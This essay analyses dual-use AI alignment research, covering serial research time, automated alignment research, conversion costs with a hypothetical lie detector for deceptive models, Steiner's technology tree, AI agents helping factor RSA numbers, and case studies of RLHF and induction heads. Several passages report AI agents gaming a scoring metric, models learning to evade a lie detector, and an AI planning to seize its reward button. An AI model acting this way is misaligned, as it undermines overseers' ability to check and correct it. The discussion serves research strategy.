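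Soares's rule of thumb is that the closer research is to observing how present systems behave, the more people can do it in parallel. Work that needs a new theory of minds or optimisation is more serial, and in the worst case it has to wait for a new generation of researchers who grew up with the half-finished theory and can see past it. He therefore worries much less about theoretical alignment research that might advance capabilities than about practical research that might.

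A commenter asked whether building an unaligned AGI also has serial parts. If it does, an alignment project that only adds to the parallel part of capabilities research doesn't bring AGI closer, and the harm in Soares's example disappears. The commenter guessed that Soares thinks few serial steps to unaligned AGI remain. Others do think so, and believe that AI companies can reach AGI by scaling up what they have. On that view, a faster chip or a cheaper training method would bring AGI closer, but a clever new idea might not.

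Another commenter pointed out that Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, whereas engineering can speed up a great deal when a country assigns many people to it in wartime. The reply was that alignment isn't engineering yet, because nobody knows what doing it would involve even in principle, but that many engineers can help once somebody works that out. This is a fair answer from someone who believes that alignment needs a new theory. It won't persuade anyone who expects today's training methods to be enough, because they think the engineering has already begun.

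One commenter proposed breaking up the 25-year chunks through what they called "alignment escape velocity". People would need only alignment techniques good enough for current systems. Those systems would then help extend the techniques to the next generation before anyone built it, and so on. The techniques would have to stay ahead of capabilities throughout, which the commenter thought would probably require an agreement not to build AI more powerful than people know how to align.

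Someone else, who also asked Soares for numbers, cared less about the date of AGI than about the time between people understanding its basic shape and the arrival of strong superintelligence. This commenter guessed that each doubling of that period was worth about 0.5 to 1 per cent of the value of the future. A reply suggested that the period would probably be negative, because people would build superintelligence before they understood what it was made of. This disagreement over whether the period will be positive makes it hard to put a value on doubling it.

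### Having something to study

Many people who do capabilities research for the sake of alignment believe that nobody can align a kind of system that doesn't exist yet. Kaj Sotala gives an argument for this in *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position isn’t discussed more* (2022). He gave up researching AI strategy because everything depended on what AGI would look like, and one false assumption about that might make a whole paper worthless.

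His argument is partly about timing. Computers keep getting faster, so if people put off capabilities research, they may later make a lot of progress in a short burst, leaving alignment researchers no time to study the results. Progress made now is slower, which gives them more time. He cites as evidence Redwood Research, which studies language models because it thinks they resemble later, more dangerous systems. Nobody could have done that work before deep learning (the training of large neural networks) took off. If the deep learning era had started later and been shorter, the group would have had less time.

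Sotala adds that better systems can give companies their own reasons to work on alignment. InstructGPT confidently made up answers to questions it couldn't answer correctly. A company that wants to sell accurate answers has to learn how to detect the made-up ones.

An example from the discussion of Soares's post supports Sotala. People can make little sense of what the parts of a small, shallow image-recognition network respond to if it has learned only to read handwritten digits, but they can mostly make sense of the parts of much deeper networks trained on a large collection of photographs. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks therefore had to wait for someone to build these deeper networks before they had useful ones to study.

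The same case shows the limits of the argument, because building a network doesn't reveal how it works. One commenter compared most capabilities research to testing a new engine and finding that it runs surprisingly well. The test gives the engineer a few bits of information, but to learn how the engine works, someone has to open it up and put in thermometers and pressure sensors. Sotala answered that nobody can put sensors in an engine before it exists. Both points are true, so a new capability helps alignment only if somebody then investigates how it works, which is a separate task that needs its own funding.

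One commenter made a more damaging reply about timing. If capabilities research now doesn't slow the later stages, then speeding it up by some number of years is like putting every alignment researcher to sleep for that long. They wake up with better systems to study, but they have lost all the work they would have done in the meantime. Sotala's argument therefore holds only if something other than capabilities research, such as a shortage of hardware, is holding AGI back. The commenter thought the hardware was already more than sufficient.

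Another commenter framed the disagreement as a choice between ten years in which alignment researchers see the kind of AI that will become AGI only in the last two, and six years in which they see it throughout. If a year with the right systems to study counts as 1 and a year without them counts as *w*, the ten-year path is worth 8*w* + 2 and the six-year path is worth 6, so the shorter path is better if *w* is less than one half. Someone like Sotala, who thinks work done without those systems may be worthless, would choose six years. Soares would choose ten, because a chain of ideas that takes eight years doesn't fit into six.

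Sotala's argument was stronger before language models existed, as a commenter had already noted in 2022. If today's systems are the kind that will become dangerous, alignment researchers can already see what they need to see, and any year they lose from now on is one of the more valuable ones. The argument remains strong only for people who expect dangerous AI to come from a design that nobody has built yet.

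### AI researchers that think faster than people

Soares's 25 years are years of human thought, but AI models may do some of the thinking. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* (2023) suggests that companies will be able to run hundreds of thousands of models that are less capable than people overall but think 10 to 100 times faster. If such models could do the serial work, a 25-year chunk would take two and a half years at 10 times human speed and three months at 100 times.

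All of that saving comes from the speed. Having hundreds of thousands of models doesn't shorten the serial chunks, for the same reason that hiring doesn't. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the exact limit. If a tenth of a job has to be done in order, adding processors can never make the whole job more than ten times faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the law to research, treating new ideas as the part that has to be done in order. In Liang's model, more AI agents can't shorten the chain of ideas, but an AI that thinks 100 times faster than a human researcher could get through a year of it in a few days.

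Companies already sell speed separately from intelligence. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs the same model up to 14 times faster than the standard service does.

But thinking may not take up all of the 25 years. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that training runs and experiments contain computations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each one. If 5 of the 25 years are spent waiting for experiments and the other 20 thinking, an AI that thinks 100 times faster cuts the thinking to about ten weeks, but the chunk still takes more than five years.

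Compute research that produces faster chips shortens the experiments on alignment's critical path, which adding more ordinary chips would not do. It also shortens the experiments on the way to AGI.

Trammell also argues that a large population of AI researchers is useful only if its members don't all do the same thing. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, saw this kind of overlap among nine AI agents at Anthropic. The agents worked on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, which stands in for the problem of people supervising AI smarter than themselves. The agents soon settled on a few directions when they chose their own, and made faster progress when each started from a different idea.

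A score of 0 on the task meant that the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant that it did as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. However, a computer could score every attempt, which is not true of most alignment research. When the team tried one of the agents' best ideas in Anthropic's real training process, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

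This is good evidence that AI can speed up the parallel part of alignment research, where people can agree on a score in advance. It is much weaker evidence about Soares's four chunks, the work that nobody knows how to score. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) often expected AI to have more trouble coming up with research ideas than carrying them out. Two of them said the hard part is judging ideas, because AI can easily produce any number of them but even experts with decades of experience struggle to pick the good ones.

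Faster thinking also speeds up capabilities research. If AI makes everything ten times faster, alignment takes 2.5 years instead of 25 and AGI arrives in 2.6 years instead of 26, so the margin shrinks from a year to five weeks. A project that would have set alignment back two years relative to AGI now sets it back ten weeks, which is still more than the margin. Speeding up both sides equally therefore doesn't change whether a project makes alignment finish too late. But if 5 of alignment's 25 years can't be hurried and everything on the way to AGI can, alignment takes 7 years and finishes more than four years after AGI arrives.

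The outlook is much better if the speed-up goes mainly to alignment. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sets as its milestone an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, because people could then do at least as well as they would have alone, and much sooner. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* describes a cautious group of developers that makes its AI systems very productive, then stops dangerous capabilities research and sets them to work on alignment. Even a small lead over competitors might be enough. With a pause of two and a half years and a tenfold speed-up, Soares's 25-year chunks would be finished before AGI arrived, and a project that had earlier shortened the time to AGI by two years might have been worth it if it helped the cautious group stay ahead.

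The plan depends on stopping at the right moment, and on AI researchers whose work people can trust even when they can't score it. The agents Wen and colleagues tested found ways to game the scoring. On the mathematics task, for instance, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct, which let them score well without solving the problem they had been given.

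## What conversion costs consist of and when conversion happens

A result doesn't bring alignment or dangerous AI any closer until somebody uses it, and many results go unused. The ratio test and the lead-time criterion both ignore this and treat a project's effects as automatic. To use a result for a new purpose, people have to learn that it exists, acquire the know-how behind it, adapt it to their own systems, pay for the computation to run it, and have a reason to do so.

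Suppose a small alignment group builds a lie detector for language models. The detector reads the numbers inside a model while the model writes, and flags statements that conflict with what the model has stored as true. The group wants to catch AI systems that hide what they are doing. A chatbot company could use the same tool to reduce made-up answers.

### Finding the result and learning how it works

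If the group posts a paper online, the company can find out about the detector with almost no effort. Secrecy makes this harder, but partial secrecy is difficult to maintain. Even if the group announces only that the detector works and gives no details, the company learns that a search for one is likely to succeed.

Secrecy also keeps results from people the group would like to help. In one forum discussion of dual-use research, a commenter worried that alignment researchers who withhold their insights will leave their colleagues uninformed while capabilities researchers keep talking to each other. The commenter's example was early AI agents built on language models, which a few alignment researchers had anticipated but which surprised many others.

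Know-how is harder to pass on. In *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (1994), the innovation researcher von Hippel argued that information can be costly to transfer. Economists used to assume that copying it is nearly free, and Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1962 that a buyer can reproduce it "at little or no cost". Von Hippel defined the stickiness of a piece of information as the extra spending needed to move it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. Stickiness therefore depends on the user as well as on the information. Conversion cost does too, so the lie detector may be cheap for the chatbot company to convert and very expensive for a university.

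One cause of stickiness is that experts often can't put into words what they do. Von Hippel quotes a scientist on the difficulty of copying a gravitational-wave detector. Success might depend on how the original builder glued on the sensors, and the builder might forget to mention that the technician always weighs them down with a copy of the journal *Physical Review*. Examples in machine learning include settings found by trial and error and data discarded without mention. Releasing the code and the trained model removes much of this problem, so it can help conversion more than the paper does.

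*Technology transfer by multinational firms* (Teece, 1977) measured the cost of passing on know-how by counting the resources that companies used to move a manufacturing technology to a plant in another country. Von Hippel reports that across the 26 projects Teece studied, transfer took between 2 and 59 per cent of total project costs, with an average of 19 per cent. These figures leave out the knowledge already contained in machines, blueprints and technical specifications.

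Transferring AI research could cost less than this, because code can be copied in seconds and factory routines can't. It could also cost more, because both sides in Teece's projects cooperated and the technology kept its original purpose, while the chatbot company would have to adapt the detector to a new use without the alignment group's help. The spread is more informative here than the average, because it shows that the cost can vary thirtyfold among projects of the same broad kind. A funder who knows only that a proposal is "interpretability" or "robustness" therefore knows little about what it would cost to convert.

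Users can also pay to convert a result sooner. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, a companion study of 20 international projects, found that companies could set up a foreign plant faster if they spent more. Hurrying was relatively more expensive when nobody had sold products made with the technology before, as is usually the case with a new research result. This favours rich users, since a large AI company can pay to have the lie detector working next month, while a charity with the same need has to wait.

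### Adapting the result and paying to run it

Once the company's engineers understand the detector, they still have to make it work on their own model. How hard this is depends on what they already know. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defines the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and apply it commercially, and argues that this ability depends mostly on prior related knowledge. In one experiment it cites, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP, another language, much more effectively than students who had never programmed.

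Firms acquire absorptive capacity partly as a by-product of their own research. Von Hippel mentions a similar finding from agriculture, where people who did no research of their own borrowed little from anyone else's. A company that continually trains large language models can absorb almost any result in machine learning, including those alignment researchers publish, but a group of six alignment researchers can't absorb a method for training on ten thousand chips, however clearly the company explains it. Cohen and Levinthal add that a firm that neglects a field early may never catch up. A charity that wants alignment researchers to benefit from capabilities work may therefore have to pay for their training years before there is a particular result to convert.

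Cohen and Levinthal also describe "gatekeepers", people who follow outside research and translate it for their colleagues. An alignment team inside an AI company does this job for alignment research. Its members help the company adopt safety methods, but they also make it easier for colleagues to notice that a safety method would improve the product. The opposite is the "not-invented-here" syndrome, in which a group becomes so used to its own specialised language that it stops taking in outside ideas. This keeps some alignment results from reaching capabilities researchers, but it also keeps some out of the systems they were meant to make safe.

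Some of the information needed to adapt a result is hard to get except where the result will be used. Von Hippel and a colleague studied 27 breakdowns of machines that assembled circuit boards. The engineers who diagnosed them moved between the development laboratory and the factory about twice per problem, because they couldn't tell in advance which facts about the factory would matter. An alignment researcher outside the big AI companies is like an engineer who can't visit the factory. Wen and colleagues found that one of their agents' best ideas made no clear difference in Anthropic's real training process, which they could test only because they had access to it.

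Conversion also includes the cost of computation. If the detector adds 5 per cent to the cost of every answer, the chatbot company will pay that for as long as it uses the tool. Alignment users may need to test the detector on the largest models, which few of them can afford to run, let alone retrain. Compute research that makes experiments cheaper helps both sides, but it matters more to whichever side couldn't afford the experiment before.

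Commercial demand can pay for all of this, but no company's revenue depends on detecting models that hide their plans, at least until customers or regulators require it.

Some advocates of alignment research want governments to create that demand. They compare alignment to solar power, which cost about $100 a watt in the 1970s and now costs less than $0.30 after decades of investment. They hope that public money for neglected alignment methods will turn an expensive precaution into the cheapest way to build a good product. A critic of the proposal pointed out that companies could claim the subsidies for capabilities work by calling it safety. The comparison is weak here because alignment can't be measured as easily as watts of solar power.

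### Measured gains and assurance

People who use a result for safety and people who use it for capabilities would face unequal conversion costs even with equal budgets, because they need different evidence before they can rely on it.

The chatbot company only needs to see an improvement. If 8 per cent of its chatbot's answers contain something made up and the detector brings this down to 6 per cent, a few thousand answers from each version are enough to show the difference. If the detector stops working next year, the company will get complaints and switch it off.

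Someone who relies on the detector to catch a very capable AI with hidden aims needs assurance that it will work on the most dangerous lies. The main difficulty is that nobody can collect a sample of these beforehand, because they would come from a system more capable than any the group has studied, possibly one that knows about the detector. If the detector catches 3,000 lies in a row, the group can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than about one in a thousand, but only among lies like those in the tests.

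This is why people can disagree about how much work a conversion takes even when they agree about the engineering. In another forum discussion, one commenter argued that the methods companies use to keep AI agents on task could serve alignment "at very low cost". A critic replied that this assumes somebody has already solved deception and the problem of AI systems that meet the measure of a goal without achieving the goal. The first commenter answered that the methods address only part of the problem. Both can be right, because adapting a method may take a week, while it may not be possible to show that it works on a deceptive system.

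Some alignment uses need less assurance. A researcher can use the detector to get ideas about how models represent truth, with little harm if it is often wrong. A detector that catches half of all lies is also worth having as one safeguard among several. Some capabilities uses, on the other hand, need a lot of assurance. A hospital, for example, will want more than a promising average before it lets a model prescribe drugs. Assurance takes the most work when people plan to rely entirely on a single method.

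### A formula for the net effect

A home-made model, which comes from nowhere in the literature, can show how much these costs matter:

V = pA·a − pK·k·(1 − r)

V is the project's expected effect on lead time in months, so a positive V is good. The other symbols mean the following:

- *a* is how many months sooner alignment arrives if people put the result to its alignment use.
- *k* is how many months sooner dangerous AI arrives if people put it to its capabilities use.
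- *pA* and *pK* are the chances that people make the alignment use and the capabilities use. Each falls as the cost of that use rises.
- *r* is the chance that others would have found the result anyway.

Suppose the lie detector would bring alignment forward by 6 months and dangerous AI forward by 4, others had an even chance of finding it anyway, and the capabilities use is 90 per cent likely. The expected harm is 0.9 × 4 × 0.5 = 1.8 months. If the chance of the alignment use, pA, is 50 per cent, the expected benefit is 3 months and V is +1.2. If pA is 20 per cent, the expected benefit is 1.2 months and V is −0.6. V changes sign when pA is 30 per cent. The research is the same in both cases, so the difference in V comes entirely from how hard it is to put the detector to its alignment use.

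A value as low as 0.2 is easy to reach, because the chances of completing each step multiply. If alignment users have a 90 per cent chance of completing each of the first four steps, but only a 30 per cent chance of getting enough assurance to adopt the detector, their overall chance is about 20 per cent. For the capabilities use to be 90 per cent likely, the company needs about a 98 per cent chance at each of the five steps, which is plausible if it has money, expertise and customers waiting.

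A funder can change these chances. The following table compares three ways of handling the detector, keeping a at 6, k at 4 and r at 0.5. The probabilities are again invented.

| What the funder does | pA | pK | V in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the paper | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| Publishes it and pays for tests by alignment users | 0.5 | 0.9 | +1.2 |
| Shares it with a few alignment groups only | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.2 |

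In this example, raising pA by 0.1 gains 0.6 months, while lowering pK by 0.1 gains 0.2 months. Funding alignment users is therefore a better use of money than secrecy, unless secrecy costs very little or is very effective. Secrecy looks better when a is smaller or r is lower.

The formula questionably uses r to reduce only the harm, not the benefit. This is reasonable if the other discoverers would be companies that keep the method to themselves, since alignment researchers would then never see it. But if the others would have published, alignment researchers would have got the detector from them, and the discount should apply to both terms. At pA = 0.5, V then falls from +1.2 to 0.5 × (3 − 3.6) = −0.3. So a funder has to guess what the others would have done with the result, as well as estimate r, which is already hard.

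The months also have to be on the critical path. If the detector speeds up work that was going to finish early anyway, then a is zero, for the reason Soares gave, and reducing conversion costs won't help.

### Steiner's technology tree

A result may lead to dangerous AI through several later technologies, and a single number for each use doesn't show that route. Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, pictures these routes as a technology tree, like the diagrams in strategy games where discovering one technology makes others available.

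In Steiner's game, each technology in a tech tree becomes available faster if its links to the technologies before it are strong. Some of the technologies on the far side of the tree are superintelligent AIs, either good or bad, and the hastiest researchers start building one as soon as it is available. The aim is to make a good superintelligence available before any bad one. This would be easy if everyone cooperated, but some players want to discover as much as possible, some want profits, and some want superintelligence as soon as possible, good or bad. Even the players who share the aim have trouble coordinating.

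Steiner's advice depends on how strong a player is. A strong player should take the shortest path to a good technology that doesn't pass too close to a bad one. A weak player can't decide where the field goes, and most alignment funders are in this position. A weak player should work out which methods will probably dominate and do research that would give good AI an advantage if they do.

Commenters pointed out that the tree changes with the available hardware. One suggested that if the computers of 2023 couldn't support a dangerous AI even with the best possible algorithms, no algorithm was an immediate threat until someone built better chips. Computation would then be a large conversion cost on the way to dangerous AI, and chip research would be the thing to worry about. Another thought the hardware was already sufficient and only a good enough algorithm was missing. In that case, computation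 would add a negligible conversion cost, and a clever idea could be dangerous as soon as it appeared.

Steiner distinguishes two ways alignment research becomes dual-use. Inherent dual use happens when alignment itself is what other people want, as with RLHF. Instrumental dual use happens when alignment researchers develop a component, such as robustness, for a larger plan, and other people use it without the rest of the plan.

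Alignment and capabilities can be hard to separate. AutoGPT, an early agent program, split a task into parts and passed them to the language model GPT. It depended on GPT's tendency to follow instructions, so GPT's alignment became a component of a more capable system.

The distinction matters for the V model because it affects how pA and pK move together. With inherent dual use, the alignment work and the product are the same thing, so whatever makes one use easier usually makes the other easier too. With instrumental dual use, a company can adopt the component today, but the alignment use has to wait until other people finish the rest of the plan, so pK can be close to 1 while pA stays low for years.

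Steiner thinks inherent dual use is the less threatening kind. A method of giving an AI its motives that is good enough to make bad superintelligence possible is presumably good enough to help with the good kind too. He accepts only part of this argument, because alignment methods can raise the profits from building larger models before anyone understands how to make those models safe. For example, suppose an AI is trained to get a human to press a reward button. While the AI is weak, it gets the reward by doing what the human wants, so the training makes it more valuable, but once it is strong enough, it can plan to seize the button.

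For any proposal, Steiner recommends asking, "Would other people like to use this too?" and then how they could use it for purposes unrelated to alignment. Other people would plainly want to use the lie detector, and some of the possible uses are less obvious. A company could run the detector over a model's answers and train the next model on those that pass. It could also penalise a model during training whenever the detector goes off. This penalty might make the model more truthful, or it might teach the model to state falsehoods in ways the detector misses. In the second case, the capabilities use would ruin the alignment use, and the V model would be too optimistic because it treats the two as separate terms.

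Steiner worries less about alignment research that makes existing products 5 per cent better than about research that makes a new kind of capability possible. He also thinks a few alignment researchers can matter, even among some 300,000 people working on AI. Only about 50 papers at a leading machine-learning conference in 2022 dealt with robustness in deep learning, so one good paper was a fiftieth of that subfield. Most of those papers were aimed at present-day products, and he guesses that effectively about ten people work on the kind of robustness that matters for superintelligence. Even if that number is wrong, he is right that people who choose topics because they matter for very powerful AI will tend to find results that matter for building it.

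### AI agents and the cost of adaptation

AI agents can now do much of the engineering that used to make adaptation slow. Two factoring records from September 2026 give some idea of the effect. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given very large number. Researchers measure progress by factoring a published set of challenge numbers, and the record had stood at 829 bits since 2020.

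On 3 September, Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number, using a known algorithm and the open-source program CADO-NFS. According to a Slovak news report by kjfriedo, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, the company's Devin agents helped to move the heavy parts of the calculation to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also train AI, and helped with tuning and organising the runs. The calculation took about 4,900 GPU-days, or roughly two weeks on many chips, at an estimated cost of $414,000. Lu put the cost of sieving, the longest stage, at about a tenth of what it had been with the best publicly known methods. Sieving used more than three-quarters of the GPU time, so at the old cost that stage alone would have come to about $3 million.

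The next record came sixteen days later. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) published the two prime factors of an 896-bit number, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. He too had used the AI to adapt existing factoring software to GPUs, as *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) explains. The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, more than twice the GPU time of the earlier record. But Weis ran it on idle GPUs, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026), so the computation step can be nearly free for an organisation that already owns the chips.

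Agents have since done more than move old software to new hardware. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that agents working with cryptographers found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys and also cut the cost of forging signatures made with them. The 2048-bit keys that are standard today remain secure. On a smaller scale, the blog post *quadratic sieve* describes using OpenAI's coding agent Codex to put a simpler factoring algorithm on a consumer graphics card, and reports that the agent was very good at basic coding.

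The two records are good evidence that agents reduce the work of adapting software. It is hard to say by how much, because nobody ran the same projects without agents for comparison and GPUs had also improved since 2020. The software was also for factoring both before and after it was adapted, whereas turning an alignment method into a product can require an extra idea about what else the method is good for. Agents may be able to supply that idea as well.

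Factoring also has a perfect test. Anyone can multiply Weis's two primes to check the answer, and an agent speeding up the code can check its progress every few minutes. Many capabilities uses have a similar test, but alignment uses that need assurance don't. So agents will probably lower conversion costs more for capabilities uses than for alignment uses, at least until someone finds a nearly equally good test for alignment work.

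If agents raise pK from 0.5 to 0.9 but pA only from 0.3 to 0.35, and the other numbers stay the same, V falls from +0.8 to +0.3. But agents that make a result easier to convert probably also make it easier for others to find. If r also rises from 0.5 to 0.8, V is +1.4, because the company would most likely have had the method anyway. So it is unclear whether easier conversion makes a typical alignment project better or worse on balance.

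The effect of agents on results that are already public is easier to predict. An alignment group may have published a method in 2022 because adapting it for capabilities work would have taken a team of specialists a year, and no company would have paid for that. If agents can now do the job in a week, anyone can adapt the method, and the group can't withdraw it. Researchers who publish today because conversion looks too expensive are also assuming that agents won't become cheap and capable enough to do it within a few years.

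## Alignment results turned to capabilities use

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was easy to convert to capabilities use because the alignment researchers who developed it worked for the company that put it into a product, but the conversion still took more than five years. Other researchers took less than a year to turn work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, into a new design for language models.

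### RLHF, from backflips to ChatGPT

For many tasks, good performance is easy to recognise but hard to specify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. Nobody knows how to write a formula that scores its movements, and a simple formula will often reward behaviour that nobody wanted. The team linked this difficulty to fears about AI systems whose objectives differ from ours, and hoped that a way of communicating our real objectives would be a significant step towards addressing those fears.

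Their method runs three processes at once:

1. An AI acts in a video game or a simulated world, and a person watches pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
2. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learns to score clips in a way that accounts for the person's choices.
3. The AI trains by reinforcement learning to earn high predicted scores, which produces new clips for the person to compare.

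If the predictor gives two clips total scores of A and B, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is e^A / (e^A + e^B). Equal scores give a chance of 50 per cent, and a lead of 2 points gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the predictor until these chances fit the person's choices as closely as possible. The predictor can then score clips that nobody has watched, so people had to give feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the AI did. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip with about an hour of human time.

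According to the introduction of the 2017 paper, handling goals that are hard to specify would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". A funder who read this would have known that the method could make AI more useful in general, but not that it would help companies sell chatbots.

Christiano also wanted to get a basic version of training on human judgements running so that researchers would move on to the harder problem of what to do when people can't judge an AI's work. By his account, most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 took no interest in that problem because they thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. A mid-2017 prototype with a language model didn't look good enough to scale up, and OpenAI's first full project of this kind finished in 2019.

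Ouyang, Wu and colleagues then applied the method to GPT-3 to build InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts for the model to imitate. They also ranked the model's answers to 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the language model to earn high scores from the reward model.

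People preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time. Training the larger InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. That figure leaves out the contractors' wages and the years of research since 2017.

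The team itself wrote that spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers had. The blog post *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* recommended the work even to people who cared only about capabilities. So the work's use for capabilities was public knowledge before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

InstructGPT gained much more in popularity than in ability. GPT-3 could already do many of the same tasks if prompted carefully, and RLHF lowered the model's scores on several standard language tests. The team recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training back in. RLHF mainly made existing abilities easier to use, so if it brought dangerous AI closer, it did so largely by attracting customers and investors.

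InstructGPT's gain in alignment was a gain in following instructions, including bad ones. It made up information about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks where it should have relied on a supplied text. When asked for respectful answers, it produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic ones than GPT-3, but when asked for toxic text, it was much more toxic.

### How many weeks RLHF cost

Christiano and the commenter who estimated that ChatGPT had led to $10 billion of extra investment disagreed less as the argument went on. The commenter was counting all investment in AI, which he guessed would be $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano had assumed a much narrower category of investment, and he was happy to accept an increase of that size in the broader total.

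Christiano thought that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI 1 to 4 weeks closer. The commenter said 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected more of the new money to go directly into building AGI. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which is at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI a few days closer.

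These are guesses, but they show how much benefit RLHF needed to provide. If it shortened lead time by a few days, it was worth doing as long as it brought alignment forward by a week. If it shortened lead time by eight weeks, it had to save alignment researchers about two months of work on the critical path. That is a small saving to expect from a method that a whole field has built on, but too much to expect if RLHF has no bearing on superintelligence. Whether RLHF was worth doing depends more on how much it helped alignment than on the billions of dollars.

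Christiano argues that RLHF benefited alignment because people can't make progress on hard alignment problems before they have solved the basic ones. Proposals for supervising stronger systems, such as having two AIs debate while a person judges, use much of the same technique. Critics answer that RLHF mostly served commercial products. Their view gets some support from Ouyang and colleagues, who say their approach doesn't directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

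One commenter thought the best argument against the early work was that alignment researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and lost little. The follow-up work had to wait for bigger models anyway, because debate and similar methods needed models about a hundred times larger than the commenter had expected before they began to work in interesting ways.

People also disagree about whether someone else would have developed RLHF. Christiano thinks so, because he believes the team that built ChatGPT belonged to a researcher who already specialized in reinforcement learning. His critic replied that the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to have set up RLHF was Anthropic, which many of the same people had founded. Microsoft then released a Bing chatbot that was hostile to some of its users. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and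 the critic took this as evidence that the alternatives to RLHF were worse. Someone else blamed poor training data, because the chatbot repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF didn't, but neither side could check what Microsoft had done.

The critic also recalled that before ChatGPT, several alignment researchers doubted that RLHF would matter much commercially. As far as he remembered, Christiano was one of them. They reasoned that if it were going to matter, people looking for profit would already have been working on it. If the critic is right about the size of RLHF's commercial effect, this reasoning was a bad way to predict it. Companies can overlook a profitable method for years, particularly if most of their researchers think it impractical.

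By 2026 this research was clearly being used for capabilities. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning after the main training as critical to the success of language models, and cites the 2017 paper and InstructGPT, among other work, in support. The net effect on alignment remains as disputed as it was in 2023.

### Induction heads and new architectures

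Interpretability researchers hope to make AI safer by working out how neural networks reach their answers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), written with that aim, describes a small mechanism called an induction head inside Transformers, the standard design for language models. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a text and the model later reads "Harry", an induction head finds what followed "Harry" last time and predicts "Potter". The paper suggests that induction heads may account for most of a model's ability to learn from the text it is given, though it describes its evidence as preliminary and indirect.

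Induction heads depend on attention, the part of a Transformer that compares each word with the words before it. Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts, because ten times as much text needs a hundred times as many comparisons. State space models instead keep a running summary of fixed size, so their computation grows roughly in line with the length of the text, but in 2022 they were worse than Transformers at language.

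In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues used the work on induction heads to find out why state space models were worse than transformers at modelling language. They gave small models two toy tests. In the first, a special symbol appears in a string of letters, and when it appears again the model has to recall which letter followed it the first time. In the second, the model sees several pairs of letters and numbers, then one of the letters again, and has to recall its number. Existing state space models did badly, and the team concluded that they lacked two abilities, remembering what came after an event and comparing distant parts of a text. They designed a new layer, H3, to supply both. One component holds recent words in a short queue, another stores a word for the rest of the text, and the layer makes comparisons by multiplying their outputs by the current input.

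The table gives the results. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

| Type of layer | First test, % correct | Second test, % correct | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100 | 100 | 20.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap. A version that kept two attention layers reached 19.6 and beat the Transformer, but Gated State Spaces with two attention layers reached 19.8, so most of that gain came from mixing in attention layers rather than from H3. The toy tests were an imperfect guide, since S4D beat Gated State Spaces on both but did worse on real text.

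Converting the idea took almost no work. The paper on induction heads was public, and the first toy test uses strings of 30 symbols, so designers can try a new layer on it with little compute. Making the models run efficiently was harder. State space models should have been faster than attention but ran slowly on GPUs, so the team had to write a new algorithm before they could train models with 2.7 billion parameters.

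Others soon built on the result. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) extended the toy tests and used them to choose a design without attention. It matched a 335-million-parameter Transformer with 20 per cent less training computation. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) built partly on H3 and used induction heads as one of two tasks to guide their design. In that design, each new word affects what the model keeps in its summary and what it discards. Their 3-billion-parameter model matched Transformers twice its size.

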